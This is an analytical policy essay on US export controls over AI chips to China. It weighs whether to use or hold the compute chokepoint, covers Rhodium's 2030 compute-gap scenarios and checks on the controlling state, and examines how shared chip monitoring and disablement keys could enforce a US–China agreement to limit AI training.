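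Believing that the next few years are decisive doesn't settle whether to use the chokepoint now, though. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for American companies to slow down for safety's sake, combined with coordination with China and "holding the line on export controls". The controls are a form of denial that keeps China from overtaking while the United States slows down. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) would threaten to throttle trade to get China to slow down too. They argue that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently second. Their plan is coercion, which requires the United States to have something left to withhold or to be willing to give back something it has already withheld. Short timelines raise the value of both denial now and a threat that could produce a deal in the same few years.

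### If the effects of AI are gradual

Others doubt that a lead of some months will decide much. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy, engineering talent and logistics also matter. He also sees a tension in Amodei's position, because we couldn't assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those other factors irrelevant.

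Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* concludes that looser chip controls may make sense if AI develops more gradually. It adds that the controls have had limited effect, since DeepSeek and Alibaba produced popular and capable open models despite them, and Zhipu, another Chinese lab, used Huawei's chips to build a model that is far cheaper than comparable American ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because DeepSeek and Alibaba relied heavily on American chips and we don't know how good their models would have been with more of them.

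Compute would also remain useful if AI's effects were gradual. Parrack puts the total American advantage at about nine to one, and argues that the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China even if their models were equally good. But a gradual path would give China more time. If the benefits of a lead take a decade to arrive, the United States has to keep its lead that long, and Chinese chipmakers may have solved their production problems by then. A gradual path also makes holding the chokepoint in reserve more attractive, because the important crisis could come in the 2030s instead of the next two years.

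### A worked illustration

Suppose a chokepoint lasts 5 years if the controlling state uses it and 10 if the state holds it in reserve. Using it brings 1 unit of benefit a year, or 5 in total. Each year there is a 5% chance of a crisis in which the threat of exclusion would be worth B units, but a state can make that threat only if it has not already used the chokepoint.

With a 5% chance of a crisis each year, the chance of at least one in 10 years is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. Holding is therefore worth about 0.4 × B, which exceeds 5 only if B is above roughly 12.5, meaning the threat has to be worth more in one crisis than twelve years of ordinary use. B is an average over success and failure, so if the threat would work only one time in three, success has to be worth about 37 units.

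| Change to the example | B above which holding wins |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5 |
| Crisis probability of 10% a year | 7.7 |
| Crisis probability of 2% a year | 27 |
| Chokepoint lasts only 5 years even if held | 22 |
| Use brings 3 units a year | 37 |
| Each later year counts 10% less than the one before | 15 |
| During its 5 years of use, the chokepoint still has half its value in a crisis | 17 |

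The row in which the chokepoint lasts 5 years whether or not it is used assumes that the target would build substitutes anyway. Holding the chokepoint in reserve can still be the better choice in that case, because a large enough crisis might come within those 5 years. The row with 3 units a year is a crude version of Anthropic's view that the near future matters more. If Anthropic is right, waiting for a crisis is worthwhile only if using the chokepoint then would bring a very large benefit.

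Axelrod and Iliev's model handles repeated use better. They wrote it for cyberattacks, where using a software flaw may lead the target to fix it. Each year the stakes are like the roll of a die, and the attacker uses the flaw only if they reach some threshold. The value V of having the flaw is

V = q(G + wsV) + (1 − q)wpV

Here q is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold, and G is the average gain when they do. The flaw survives a year of use with probability s and a year without use with probability p. The weight w is how much a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain now. Waiting is better when p is high, s is low and rare events have much larger stakes than ordinary ones.

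If a chokepoint lasts an average of 5 years in use and 10 in reserve, then s = 0.8 and p = 0.9. With w = 0.9, the formula implies that the state should use the chokepoint on any roll above 1, which is nearly always. Even if the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the state does best to act whenever they are 4 or more, which is two years out of three. This result favours early use much more than the first calculation did because acting in an ordinary year doesn't rule out acting again when the stakes are high. The case for holding back therefore depends less on how fast use wears a chokepoint out than on whether a state that is already using one can still make a threat with it.

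A government that has banned chip exports mostly can't also hold that chokepoint in reserve, because it can't threaten to withhold chips it is already withholding. It can offer to lift the ban, but Iran's experience suggests that such an offer works only if the target trusts it. Dollar sanctions, by contrast, usually hit particular banks, so a government that imposes them can still threaten the rest of the banking system.

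Both calculations treat the chance of a crisis as fixed, although a ban might provoke one, or weaken the target so much that it decides not to start one. They also leave out retaliation and harm to allies, and they assume the state knows how long the chokepoint will last. Even careful observers can badly misjudge this, as China's second rare-earth embargo shows.

Compute has more than one chokepoint. A ban on lithography machines works too slowly to be a good threat in a crisis, but a cloud company can cut off rented chips the same day. A state could reasonably use its control of lithography early and keep some control of rented compute in reserve, though it would have to accept that the rival trains models on the rented chips in the meantime.

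### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Some people want to go beyond holding the chokepoint in reserve and deliberately increase China's dependence. If Chinese companies can buy good American chips, Huawei gets fewer orders and less experience, and Chinese programmers keep writing for CUDA. Washington can also still threaten to cut off sales later. In an April 2026 interview quoted in Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity*, Nvidia's Jensen Huang called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" and compared the export controls to policies that he said had driven American telecoms companies out of most of the world.

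The January 2026 decision to license H200s moved policy in this direction. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes it as a willingness to trade strict exclusion for managed access. The Institute for Progress accepts that selling stronger chips could in theory hold back Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, but warns that it would erode America's main advantage, compute. According to The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, critics fear that American companies would finance the Chinese capabilities meant to replace them.

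The argument holds only if Beijing lets dependence grow, and so far it hasn't allowed this for chips that Chinese companies own. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*, agrees with Nvidia that American infrastructure should spread as widely as possible, but observes that Beijing wanted compute for its developers while Huawei and others built alternatives, and got it, mostly from data centres in places like Malaysia. Access to American chips didn't stop China from developing substitutes. In its August report, Rhodium Group calls it hubris to assume that governments will readily trade sovereignty for technology that the United States controls.

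Selling chips is also an odd way to build leverage, because the buyer keeps them after a cut-off. More sales would make the threat more expensive to carry out. Parekh reports that Nvidia earned $12.4 billion from China in the six months to July 2026, about 7% of its revenue. A larger share would give the company and its shareholders more reason to oppose a cut-off.

Renting out chips suits the dependence argument much better than selling them, because the owner keeps control. But Chinese labs can do a lot of research before anyone cuts off their access, and they keep the models they have trained.

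### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

In a note of 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group estimates how two American policies would affect the compute gap, the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms. In the transactional scenario, President Trump makes deals with Beijing and channels Chinese companies' remote access through the largest American cloud companies. In the enforcement scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences.

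| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement doubles the compute gap in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030, Chinese production matters at least as much as American policy. Enforcement then reduces Chinese firms' compute from 20% to about 6% of the US level if Chinese production grows slowly, and from 33% to 20% if it grows quickly.

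Huang argues that strict controls would make Chinese production grow quickly. Suppose he is completely right, so that enforcement guarantees fast growth and a transactional policy guarantees slow growth. On Rhodium's figures, the compute gap in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, and enforcement would produce the larger gap in 2027. Selling would lead to a larger gap in 2030 only if strict controls pushed Chinese production beyond Rhodium's optimistic case. Supporters of a transactional policy therefore have to rely mainly on other benefits, such as revenue, less retaliation, or US leverage in a crisis. They could also argue that the comparison should extend past 2030, since a Chinese industry that had grown quickly would probably keep growing.

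The gap doesn't measure that leverage. With the same fivefold gap, some of the Chinese compute would sit in American companies' data centres under the transactional policy, where Washington could switch it off, while nearly all of it would be beyond American reach under enforcement. A government that mainly wants a threat for a Taiwan crisis might prefer the first outcome, while one that expects AI research to speed up sharply before 2030 would care more about the difference in 2027.

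Chinese firms won't rent through approved American companies if they can get chips elsewhere without restrictions, so both policies depend on cutting off those other sources, which is hard. Nanos and colleagues say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At the ratio of power to chips in Amazon's cluster, that would be about 1.2 million chips, near the top of ChinaTalk's range for smuggling.

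Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two scenarios, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the people with influence in the White House keep changing. Nanos and colleagues say Huang was back in charge of Nvidia by 4 December, but they don't expect the old policy to return with him. A mix could be worse than following either policy consistently, because threats and partial bans would keep giving Beijing reasons to build its own chips while leaks and licences kept supplying its labs.

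## Limits on the state that controls the hub

By Rhodium Group's figures, strict enforcement would give the United States 12 times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2027. A government with that lead and the power to refuse chips to others could probably stop a foreign AI project it thought dangerous. It could also use that power to get better trade terms or keep anyone from catching up. Other governments can't tell in advance how it will use the power, and the current president's assurances are weak evidence of what the next one plans.

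Governments already interpret the same measures differently. The Commerce Department presented its remote-access rule as a way to treat rented chips like exported ones, while China's foreign ministry called the new curbs economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Allies have concerns too, and Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) reports that policymakers privately feared Washington would press companies such as ASML to set up in the United States.

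Some of the people most afraid of AI also worry about who would control it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of "lock-in", such as a lasting global dictatorship, as high if the United States races to build advanced AI and take unilateral control. They prefer an internationally agreed halt, but still rate its lock-in risk as medium. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that anyone could fully control AI development, and notes that people with very different politics think nobody should.

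### A narrow purpose

A purpose limit allows a government to use its control of a hub for only one stated aim. The EU and the United States agreed on one for SWIFT data in 2010. The US Treasury may search the data only to fight terrorism and its financing, and must have reason to suspect someone of a link to terrorism before searching for them. But the agreement covered only the data SWIFT handed over. In 2013, documents from Edward Snowden suggested that the National Security Agency was spying on SWIFT separately. The European Parliament voted to suspend the agreement, but the European Commission said it had found no breach and kept it in force.

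The American power to exclude people from dollar payments is much less limited. Under a 1977 law, a president can impose sanctions after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, and presidents decide what counts as such a threat. The Treasury built up its financial powers largely to use against terrorists and nuclear programmes, but in October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court.

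American export law also states its purposes, which are national security, foreign policy and the country's declared international obligations, though foreign policy can cover almost anything. The same law bars the government from charging a fee for an export licence. Yet in December 2025 Trump allowed chip sales to China in exchange for 25% of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). Collecting that share as an import tariff looks like a way around the ban on fees.

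For compute, a useful purpose limit would have to be much narrower than "national security". It might allow exclusion only for training a model above an agreed size without agreed safety tests. Someone outside the department that issues an exclusion order would also have to judge whether the order falls within the limit.

### Shared control

Under shared control, a government needs the consent of others before it can use the hub. The EU gained some control over American searches of SWIFT data because of where the data was stored. Until the end of 2009, the US Treasury could subpoena the copy held in Virginia. SWIFT then began to keep messages between European banks in Europe, so the US needed European help to get them. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010 and accepted a better one in July. Europol, the EU's police agency, now has to approve each American request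 for data, and overseers inside the Treasury can block individual searches.

Europol was a weak check at first. In 2011, its data-protection supervisors found that it had approved every American request, even though the requests were too vague for it to assess properly. Shared control also failed in 2018, when Europe's legal authority over SWIFT didn't stop SWIFT from suspending Iranian banks.

Control over compute is already somewhat shared, since Washington needs Dutch, Korean and Taiwanese help to enforce its rules. But those governments have often given way under pressure. The SWIFT case suggests they would have more say if they held something the United States needed and couldn't get elsewhere, such as monitoring records or part of a digital key.

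### Conditions for getting back in

An excluded party knows what it has to do to regain access if the conditions are published. The Financial Action Task Force handles this fairly well. It keeps a "grey list" of countries with weak controls on money laundering and agrees on reforms with each of them. The UAE was put on the list in March 2022 and left it in February 2024, after inspectors checked its reforms. Listed countries face extra scrutiny, which is much milder than exclusion, and the reforms are mostly technical, so a government can make them without much embarrassment.

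American chip controls usually lack such conditions. ZTE got terms it could meet, but Huawei never did. A committee of officials from several departments decides who is on the Entity List. It can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list without explaining what would change its vote.

Even clear conditions don't help if the state that set them changes its mind. Iran was meeting the terms of the nuclear deal when Trump left it in 2018. The deal was a political commitment that the Senate had never ratified, so he didn't need anyone's permission.

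### Independent review

Independent review lets someone other than the controlling government check whether an exclusion is justified. The UN has an ombudsperson for people on its list of Islamic State and al-Qaeda suspects. Since 2011, if the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, that name comes off the list after 60 days unless all 15 members of the sanctions committee agree to keep it or one of them takes the case to the Security Council. Dozens of people have come off the list this way, but the UN's other sanctions lists lack this procedure.

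Courts have been slower. In January 2013, an EU court found too little evidence for the sanctions on Bank Mellat, one of the Iranian banks that had lost access to SWIFT. The bank stayed on the sanctions list during the appeal and came off only when the nuclear deal took effect three years later. American courts usually defer to the government on national security, but in March 2021 a judge blocked an investment ban on the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi because the evidence was weak. The Pentagon dropped the case two months later.

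An AI laboratory on the Entity List would find it harder to challenge its designation in court than Xiaomi did, because American law exempts most export-control decisions from the usual court review. It can ask the government to reconsider, but the committee that listed it decides the request.

Reviewers also need protection from the states they review. The International Criminal Court, for example, may lose its bank and its software suppliers because of American sanctions. A body that reviewed AI shutdowns would be just as exposed if it relied on dollar accounts and American cloud services.

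Shared control is the only one of these limits that can physically stop the controlling state, but it takes years to negotiate. Washington could immediately publish conditions for leaving the Entity List, without anyone else's agreement. That wouldn't prevent abuse, but it would let other governments see when a company was kept on the list after meeting the conditions.

### Using compute to enforce an agreement

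Suppose the United States, China and the main chipmaking countries agreed that nobody would train a model above a certain size without passing agreed tests. Barnett and Scher call the laws, institutions and technology needed to enforce such a limit an "Off Switch". Compute could help enforce the limit in three ways.

| Tool | How it would work | What one party could still do alone |
|---|---|---|
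| Chip supply | Makers ship only to registered data centres, and violators get no more chips | The United States could halt shipments over an unrelated dispute; China could use unregistered or domestic chips |
| Monitoring | Inspectors and automatic records show how large clusters are used | The host country could expel the inspectors; any party could misuse the records to spy |
| Disablement | Chips stop if enough parties want them to | The maker's government could order a software update that bypasses the others; the host could tamper with the chips |

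Chip supply is the easiest tool to start with because the controls already exist. But it can't do much about chips already in use, and nobody is likely to register smuggled ones voluntarily. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 100,000 H100s would take about a month to do 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold for closed models in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. That many chips is less than a quarter of ChinaTalk's central estimate for smuggling. Smuggled chips are probably scattered across many sites, which makes a secret run of that size harder, but the agreement would still need a way to find them.

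Monitoring could catch a violation that supply controls miss, but the records would be valuable because they would show what each developer was training and how much compute it had. If the records were all in Virginia, the US government could subpoena them as it did SWIFT's. Storing them in a country that neither Washington nor Beijing could easily pressure would reduce this risk, and inspectors could leave with only the totals they needed.

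### Who has to agree to a shutdown

Disabling chips would need the most careful design. Cryptographers can split a digital key among several parties so that, for example, any two of three can sign an instruction but one alone can't. It matters a great deal whether the signatures stop the chip or keep it running.

| Design | Who can stop a chip | Who can keep it running |
|---|---|---|
| Two parties, both must sign to stop it | Both together | Either one |
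| Two parties, both must sign to renew its licence | Either one | Both together |
| Three parties, any two must sign to renew its licence | Any two | Any two |

If the United States and China both had to sign a stop order, either could protect its own laboratories by refusing to sign. A violator could also disconnect its data centre so that the order never arrived. Expiring licences would solve the second problem, but if both countries had to sign every renewal, either could shut down the other's laboratories during a tariff dispute by withholding its signature.

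A third keyholder would avoid both problems, but it would decide every case in which Washington and Beijing disagreed, so both would try to influence it. They might prefer a panel of several countries to a single country. The chip's maker is another weak point. If Nvidia can update a chip's basic software with its own signature, the US government could order it to remove the other parties' control. The chip would have to reject any update that lacked the same set of signatures, and Chinese engineers would have to be able to confirm this for themselves.

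### Slow decisions, vetoes and broken promises

Shared control is slow. An AI training run may last a few months, and a committee of governments can easily take longer to agree on what happened. Expiring licences help because, if licences lasted a month, the other parties could stop a suspect's chips within a month by withholding their signatures, and argue about the evidence afterwards.

A veto can also protect a violator, so the Iran nuclear deal reversed the veto's usual effect. If a party to the deal complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions came back a month later. Russia and China couldn't block this, but they refused to recognise it, which weakened enforcement.

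Reversing the veto makes both enforcement and abuse easier. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger the same procedure two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, and nearly all of the Security Council rejected the attempt. The rejection worked as a check because the sanctions needed other countries to apply them. A chip that stopped working by itself wouldn't need anyone's cooperation, so countries would have to settle any similar dispute over who still counted as a party beforehand.

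The design of an agreement can limit what the other parties lose if a government leaves, but it cannot prevent the government from leaving. If China received chips in quarterly batches, each after an inspection, either side could cheat the other out of only about one quarter's benefit. The interim deal with Iran released Iran's money in instalments for much the same reason.

### Whether slowing down at home requires slowing China

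In September 2026 Amodei argued that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risks, if developers used the time well. His plan begins with outside evaluators inside AI companies, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with China where possible. He wants to keep the chip controls throughout. Rhodium Group explains this camp's reasoning that if self-improving AI is powerful and dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept them only if China slows down too.

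If Parrack is right about how much faster American labs do research, an American lab could slow to 53% of its current speed without Chinese labs narrowing the gap, and to 37% if tighter controls doubled its compute advantage. Chinese labs that copy American models would also slow down if American labs did, so these figures may understate how much the United States could slow down without new controls.

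The amount of slowing needed matters more. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) models one of Amodei's proposals, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may be used to help build the next one. Lifland's median estimate is that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The American lead is perhaps six to nine months, so the United States could accept this delay and stay ahead without slowing China at all. Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day version without waiting for anyone else.

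Amodei's argument holds for a slowdown of a year or two, though that would use up the whole lead. But Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development. Even Anthropic's hopeful scenario gives the United States a lead of only 12 to 24 months, so controls alone wouldn't give it enough time for a slowdown that long, and it would also need China's agreement.

Trump has said that regulating AI would help China overtake the United States, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Controls on China might therefore also make limits at home easier to pass, whatever their effect on Chinese research. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

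### Whether controls on China get in the way of an agreement

Beijing's response to Amodei's essay supports the view that controls aimed at one country make it less willing to cooperate. The commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony" (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese researchers complained that he wanted cooperation and containment at once. Before the essay, an account affiliated with Chinese state television had warned that safety talks could become another way to hold China back (Thorbecke 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). A government that believes this has reason to distrust inspectors as well as export rules.

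The two governments' actions have been more encouraging than Beijing's statements. In September 2026, with the chip controls in force, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On 17 November, China's commerce ministry said the remote-access rule departed from the two leaders' consensus and threatened countermeasures, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. Two days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

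Neither side gave up much in these agreements. Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and nothing announced in 2026 limits how either country trains its models. So the controls don't prevent minor agreements, but the two countries haven't attempted one that would require major concessions.

The Cold War offers a better test. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting strategic weapons in 1972, while CoCom was still restricting technology sales to the Soviet bloc. But the two countries had roughly equal nuclear forces by then, and the embargo wasn't designed to keep the Soviet Union behind in the weapons the treaty covered. Goldstein and Salib think China would reject an AI deal that kept it permanently in second place, and Amodei's combination of a joint slowdown and continued chip controls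 could easily look to China like such a deal.

Lifland suggests instead that the United States pause AI research first, partly to show China that it is serious, and try to slow China only if negotiations fail. This would give Beijing less reason to suspect a trick, but the United States would lose some of its lead while it waited for an answer. Goldstein and Salib's threat would avoid that loss but give up the goodwill. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. If so, the better plan is the one that would get inspectors into data centres, since each side would need to see that the other had slowed down.

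### Trading chips for safety commitments

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told The Wire China (2025) that strong chip controls "should not be up for negotiation". By then the Trump administration had already reversed its H20 ban after three months of trade conflict (The Japan Times, 2025). That summer the analyst Sam Winter-Levy said officials were hesitating over new controls on chipmaking equipment because they feared losing rare earths and a trade deal (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). When Trump allowed sales of the H200 in December, the Carnegie Endowment found no Chinese concession in return. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* describes the policy as selling access to the highest bidder.

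This record makes it harder to trade chips for safety commitments. China has seen that it can get better chips for money or minerals, so it has little reason to accept limits on its own AI research in exchange. It also has less use for the chips Washington has offered. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s. Any licence is also unreliable, because a president who reversed a chip ban within three months could reverse a licence as quickly.

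China would probably value high-bandwidth memory or chipmaking equipment more, because these would ease its worst shortages. But Washington can't take back what a Chinese factory learns from them, so it would permanently give up leverage in exchange for a promise that China could break. Rented chips are safer for the United States to offer because it could cut off access at any time, but that also makes them unreliable for China.

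Thorbecke would keep chip access out of safety talks so that a quarrel over tariffs can't wreck them. That makes sense for incident channels and exchanges of information, which the United States and China both want anyway. It would be hard for an agreement to limit AI training, because the limits would have to cover chips. And if Sullivan's rule held without exception, the United States would have no way to reward China for accepting the limits.

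Congress could pass a law that forbids the president to loosen chip controls in return for trade concessions or revenue, but allows it in return for AI limits that inspectors have verified. A later Congress could repeal the law, but that would be slower and more public than changing a licence. Under current law, the president can offer to loosen chip controls in any negotiation. He and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with their tariff truce still unsettled.
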